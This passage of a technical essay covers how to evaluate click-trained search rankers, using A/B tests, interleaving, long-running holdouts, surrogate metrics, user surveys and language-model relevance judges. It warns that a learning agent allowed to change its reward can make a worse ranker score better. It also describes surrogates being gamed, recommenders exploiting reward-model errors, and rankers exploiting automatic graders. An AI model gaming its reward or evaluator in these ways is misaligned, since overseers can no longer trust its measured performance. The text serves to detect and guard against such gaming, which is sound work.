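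Letting an agent change the reward requires the most caution, because the agent can then make a worse ranker score better. Engineers can let it propose new rewards, as YouTube does, while preventing it from changing the guardrails or the code that measures them.

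## Judging whether more clicks mean better results

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10 percent, and revenue per user rose by over 30 percent. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that the bad results made people search again and click more advertisements, which had become more useful by comparison. The bug looked like a success because Bing measured its progress by its share of all searches and by revenue.

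Kohavi and colleagues break a search engine's monthly queries into three factors:

$$\text{queries}=\text{users}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The total number of queries is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test fixes the number of users, so only the other two factors can change. If queries per session rise from 2.0 to 2.2 and sessions per user fall from 10 to 9.8, each user makes 21.56 queries instead of 20, a rise of 7.8 percent, although people come back less often.

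Fewer queries per session can mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its main measure, on the assumption that satisfied people return.

### When a search engine made its results worse on purpose

Sessions per user can also be misleading for the first few days. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment on 2.2 million users of a large search engine. Half of them got an older, weaker ranker whose NDCG was about three points lower.

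Queries per session rose by over 2 percent on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for three days, then began to fall, but the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. The share of queries that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds dropped immediately, which makes it a useful early warning.

Over the whole experiment, users with the weaker ranker were active on only 0.3 percent fewer days, because most of their searches still had the same top results. Song and colleagues also looked at about 5,000 users in each group who had made at least one of roughly 450 badly affected queries. Daily sessions among those with the weaker ranker fell by about 5 percent in the first few days and by as much as 20 percent later. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the full groups, because the researchers selected these users afterwards, based on their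 searches.

The affected users' click-through rate fell for about a week and then recovered to roughly the control group's level, even though the results had not improved. People had switched to easier searches, including up to 40 percent more "navigational" ones, such as the name of a website they wanted to visit. An analyst watching only the click-through rate would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

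### Relevance judgments and estimates from logs

A team can run two checks before any user sees a new ranker. The first is to sample queries from the log, collect the old and new rankers' results for each, and have people grade them without knowing which ranker chose what. This catches page C, the clickbait, because a judge reads the page as well as the headline. If the difference in NDCG between the rankers has a standard deviation of 0.2 across queries, the team needs about $(2\times0.2/0.01)^2=1{,}600$ queries for an average difference of 0.01 to reach two standard errors. Rare queries need a separate sample.

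Judges can't tell when a result suits the query but not the person who typed it, which may be a problem on Baidu's log. Harry Shum, then head of research and development at Bing, wrote in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no perfect measure of satisfaction exists. He added that once a learning system is powerful enough, the measure chosen as a substitute strongly influences the results the system returns.

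The second check is an off-policy estimate, which uses inverse propensity scoring or the doubly robust estimator to predict the new ranker's clicks from the old ranker's log. It is quick and puts no user at risk. In *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) say that offline evaluation takes Airbnb one to two hours, while an A/B test takes weeks. But they consider it too inaccurate to choose which rankers deserve an A/B test. Unseen items and noisy weights are familiar problems, and the probabilities used to compute the weights are also hard to obtain in a complex system.

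Even a perfect estimate of clicks would favour page C. Off-policy estimates are therefore most useful for rejecting rankers that look much worse than the current one, and for finding queries where clicks are predicted to rise sharply but judged relevance falls.

### Interleaving

Interleaving mixes the results of two rankers in one list and credits each click or purchase to the ranker that supplied the item. Airbnb's version works like this:

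1. A coin toss decides which ranker goes first in every pair.
2. Each ranker offers its highest item that is not yet on the list.
3. If the two items differ, both go on the list, and each ranker gets credit for what users do with its own item.
4. If both rankers offer the same item, it goes on the list and neither gets credit.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the list is full.

For each user, the system counts which ranker won more often, then compares the number of users who favoured each.

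Suppose the old ranker orders the kettle pages A, B, C and the new one orders them C, A, B. The old ranker offers A and the new one offers C, so the list starts with A, C or C, A, depending on the coin. Both rankers then offer B. With the click probabilities from the original example, page A gets 0.4 clicks per search in first place and 0.2 in second, an average of 0.30. Page C gets 0.6 and 0.3, an average of 0.45. The coin toss removes the advantage of position, but the new ranker still wins because page C is clickbait. Interleaving can therefore identify the better ranker only if the action it counts reflects the quality of the results.

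Airbnb counts bookings, which are much harder than clicks to attract with a misleading title. Zhang and colleagues compared 29 interleaving experiments with later A/B tests of the same or nearly the same ranker. The two methods agreed on the direction of the change 82 percent of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. Interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic. When engineers tested a ranker that moved a random listing to the top, the A/B test took weeks to conclude, while interleaving detected the harm with one day of data from a fraction of the traffic.

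Some of the disagreements had an identifiable cause. One new ranker gave up a little booking probability to serve a second goal. Bookings stayed level in the A/B test, but the ranker lost significantly in interleaving because its listings appeared next to the old ranker's more attractive ones and users picked those. A ranker that adds variety or demotes clickbait could lose unfairly in the same way.

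Airbnb also uses counterfactual evaluation, which avoids mixing the lists. Each user sees one ranker's results while the system computes the other's in the background. When the user books a listing, the system compares where the two rankers placed it. Under one of Airbnb's settings, a difference of up to two positions scores zero and a lead of five positions scores $1-0.9^3\approx0.27$. Across 30 experiments, the main measure correlated at 0.65 with A/B results and needed about a fifteenth of the traffic.

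Interleaving can't show whether a ranker makes people come back, because every user sees results from both rankers.

### A/B tests with guardrails

An A/B test keeps each user on the same ranker throughout, so it can measure whether users come back as well as how often they click. For a click-trained ranker, sensible guardrail metrics include sessions per user, the share of searches that end in a long stay on a result, and how often users report or hide results. Kohavi and colleagues describe several ways to misread such a test.

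Recorded clicks can rise even when users don't click more. In one experiment, engineers added code that slightly slowed the page after each click, and recorded clicks went up. Browsers reported each click through a small background request, which some browsers cancelled when the next page opened. Safari sometimes lost over half of these requests. The delay gave more of them time to arrive. Recorded clicks rose in every browser except Internet Explorer, which did not cancel the requests, and this suggested that the increase came from more complete logging.

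Early results can show trends that don't exist. In another test, both groups had the same version of the site, yet the results showed a loss that shrank steadily for four days, as if users were getting used to a change. Early averages are noisy: when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67 percent chance of falling outside the 95 percent range for a three-week test.

A guardrail metric can pass because the test is too imprecise to detect a loss. Running a test longer makes most measures more precise, but it hardly narrows the confidence interval for sessions per user, because differences between users grow along with the average. More precision requires more users per day. Instead of accepting any result without a significant fall, a team can choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and require the whole interval to lie above it. If the limit is −0.5 percent, an interval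 from −0.8 to +0.6 percent fails.

An experiment can keep affecting users' behavior after it ends. After one 47-day experiment, the effect on sessions per user took about three weeks to disappear. The effect of a bug that gave users a very bad experience had not fully disappeared after three months. If a company reuses the same groups in its next experiment, the groups will already differ for reasons unrelated to the new ranker. Kohavi and colleagues recommend randomly assigning users to new groups for each test.

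The short duration of experiments is harder to fix. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Even with over two million users, the deliberately weakened ranker took almost that long to produce a significant fall in sessions. A ranker that favours clickbait only slightly too much would probably pass.

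### Long-running holdouts

A holdout keeps a random group of users on an old version for months or years. Collis describes one at Facebook in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Its users get none of the changes the company tests, so the holdout measures the combined effect of many launches.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes another holdout at Facebook, in which the company removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. Removing the terms against clickbait and against pages built to carry advertising had the largest effects. After a month, the group was more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three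 weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

These cases come from leaked documents and insiders' accounts, without margins of error, and they may be exceptional. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities mostly agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. The experts suspected that the public literature overstates such reversals because they make interesting stories. Kohavi and colleagues could not find any Microsoft experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But the workshop experts said reversals are more common for a few kinds of change, including changes to quality and relevance signals, which are the most relevant to click-trained rankers.

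A holdout that combines many launches doesn't identify which one caused the damage. If the old and new rankers train on a shared log, the holdout may also miss feedback effects, because each ranker learns from what the other displayed. Giving each ranker its own log fixes this, but Sigerson and colleagues note that the test may then differ from what happens after launch.

### Measuring what users learn

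People tend to ignore advertisements after seeing bad ones, and Google studied this long-term effect in detail. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) had to separate this learned response from the immediate effect of showing different ads, which is larger and varies with the season.

The first method adds a stage to the end of an A/B test. For about three months, one group of users sees the new ads while the other sees the old ones. Then both groups see the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier.

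The second method gives results sooner. One group always gets the new ads. Each day, Google also picks a fresh random sample of users who normally get the old ads and shows them the new ones for that day only. Both groups see the same ads, but only the first has weeks of experience with them, so the gap between the groups each day shows how much the first group has learned so far.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 10 percent at once, while users' willingness to click ads declines towards a level 12 percent lower. If $t$ is the number of days and the decline follows an exponential curve, revenue relative to the old system is

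$$1.10\times\bigl(1-0.12\,(1-e^{-t/30})\bigr)$$

This is a gain of 7.3 percent after a week and a loss of 2.5 percent after 90 days.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes ten experiments that varied the number and ranking of ads. Users' willingness to click approached a new level along roughly exponential curves, and the change depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked, including the quality of the page behind the ad. Google then cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, and the paper reports that both users and the business benefited.

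The finding about the page behind the ad suggests that clickbait could lead users to distrust a whole results page. But ads are labelled, so they are easy to skip, and users may find misleading headlines harder to recognise and avoid. The same experimental design would work for ordinary results if a clickbait-heavy ranker replaced the extra ads.

### Short-term measures that predict long-term ones

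Few teams can wait months for every decision, so many look for a short-term measure, called a surrogate, that predicts the long-term result. According to Sigerson and colleagues, it is often hard to beat the simplest surrogate, which is the early effect on the same measure the company cares about in the long run.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested predictions of this kind on 200 A/B tests at Netflix. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the early prediction, 79 percent also deserved launching on the two-month results. Of all the changes that deserved launching on those results, 65 percent would have been launched based on the prediction. Sigerson and colleagues cite a later report on 200 Netflix tests in which decisions at two weeks and two months agreed in 95 percent of cases. The figures are compatible if few changes deserve launching.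 If one in ten does, the rates in the 2023 paper produce about 95 percent agreement, mostly on changes to reject, even though 35 percent of the changes that deserve launching are missed.

A company with a large archive of experiments can also build a surrogate by combining several early measures, as *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) proposes. Checking which early effects accompanied good long-term effects can suggest a relationship where none exists. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will look better both early and late, even if the change did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

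Surrogates are open to reward hacking too. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds that people active after seven days tend to be active after 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven goes up, but it no longer predicts activity after 60 days. A surrogate learned from experiments on notifications may also fail for changes to ranking. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that only long experiments can show whether a surrogate still works, and that even a few are worth running.

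### Asking users

Operators can survey people who stopped searching about whether they found the answer. Questions about a particular item, such as whether it was worth the user's time, can also expose page C, which people click and then regret. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis, which found that users were less likely to consider the posts with the greatest reach "good for the world", and more likely to consider them "bad for the world", than the average post.

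Surveying a random sample of users keeps a few very active ones from dominating the answers, as they do in likes and clicks. But detecting a small change takes many answers. If 70 percent of users call an item worthwhile, detecting a one-point difference between two rankers at two standard errors takes about 16,800 answers per ranker. Questions about overall satisfaction are even less sensitive, and Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes rarely affect the answers enough to be detected in a typical experiment.

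Platforms often train a model on survey answers and use its predictions for all users. At one platform, these predictions typically correlated with real answers at only about 0.2. That may be enough to improve a ranking formula, but a team should judge the resulting ranking by real answers, especially if the predictions were part of the training reward. It should also survey randomly assigned groups and compare them, because a ranker can change which people stay long enough to answer.

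### Language models as relevance judges

Language models can grade thousands of results in the time a person takes to grade a few. These grades are a useful separate check on a ranker trained only on clicks, because the language model isn't shown which results were clicked. They are much less reliable when the ranker contains a similar model or was trained on the language model's grades.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) illustrates the circularity with BM25, a word-matching formula for ranking documents. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's own top ten, BM25 would get a perfect score however poor its results were. The same thing can happen less visibly when a language model both ranks documents and judges their relevance.

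Suppose a ranker's first result is irrelevant in 20 percent of searches, and the judge mistakes one irrelevant page in ten for a relevant one. If the two make unrelated errors, the judge approves of 82 percent of the first results, close to the true 80. If they share a weakness for the same confident but useless pages, the ranker's failures may be exactly the pages that fool the judge, and the score could reach 100 percent. A better ranker with unrelated errors, whose first result is relevant in 85 percent of searches, would score only 86.5. (The numbers are invented and the second case is extreme.)

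*Judging the Judges* (2025) describes how Clarke and Dietz built rankings with the same approach that other researchers had used to automatically grade a 2024 evaluation at TREC, a long-running series of search competitions. Their rankings consistently scored higher with the automatic grades than with human ones. This shows that someone who knows how the automatic grader works can exploit it, but not that ordinary rankers do so by accident.

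*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that training a ranker on a model's grades can create a self-reinforcing loop in which the ranker learns, without anyone intending it, to produce whatever that model approves of. It also says that the size of such biases remains largely unmeasured. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (January 2026) still found a lack of experiments on this circularity, although many papers had warned about it. The risk follows from how the method works, but there is no reliable estimate yet of how much a team should subtract from its scores to correct for it.

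*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* advises against judging results with a model if the ranking system might contain that model or a close relative of it. A model from another company's family is a better choice, though models trained on much of the same text may share errors. People should grade a random sample of the same results, and the team should check whether their grades put the competing rankers in the same order as the model's do. The team should repeat this check after each major retraining, because a model that caught the old ranker's mistakes may miss the new ranker's.

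### From symptoms to causes

Several of these symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the test should come before the remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that confirms it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks rise while judged relevance stays flat or falls | Clickbait, or judges who miss what users want | Survey users about the results on which clicks and grades disagree | If users regret the clicks, reduce their weight and set a floor on relevance; if not, revise the grading instructions |
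| Queries per user rise while sessions per user stay flat or fall | People repeat failed searches | Check how often users rephrase at once and how often a search ends in a long stay | Withdraw the change and make sessions per user a guardrail |
| Clicks rise in some browsers only | The log records more of the same clicks | Compare recorded clicks with visits to the destination pages | Fix the logging and repeat the test |
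| Fewer distinct items reach first place | Exposure collapse, or a feedback loop | Retrain without each item's average reward, then on randomised displays only, and see which restores variety | Subtract part of the average reward, or add random displays |
| Gains fade after launch | Early noise, novelty, or users who have learned to distrust the results | Give both groups the same ranker and see whether a difference remains | Extend the test before launching similar changes |
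| Predicted reward rises but live results do not | The recommender exploits errors in the reward model | Compare predictions with real responses to the recommender's own choices | Stop training earlier and reward matches with the log |
| A ranker loses in interleaving but not in an A/B test | Its items work as a set, and mixing breaks up the set | Run counterfactual evaluation, which keeps the lists whole | Rely on the A/B test for this kind of change |
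| A language model's grades rise but human grades do not | The ranker and the judge share errors | Have people grade a random sample without knowing which ranker chose each result | Replace the judge and remove its grades from training |
| Every launch passes but the long-running holdout does better | Many losses too small for single tests | Switch off groups of recent changes for random sets of users | Reverse the group that does most harm and tighten the guardrails |
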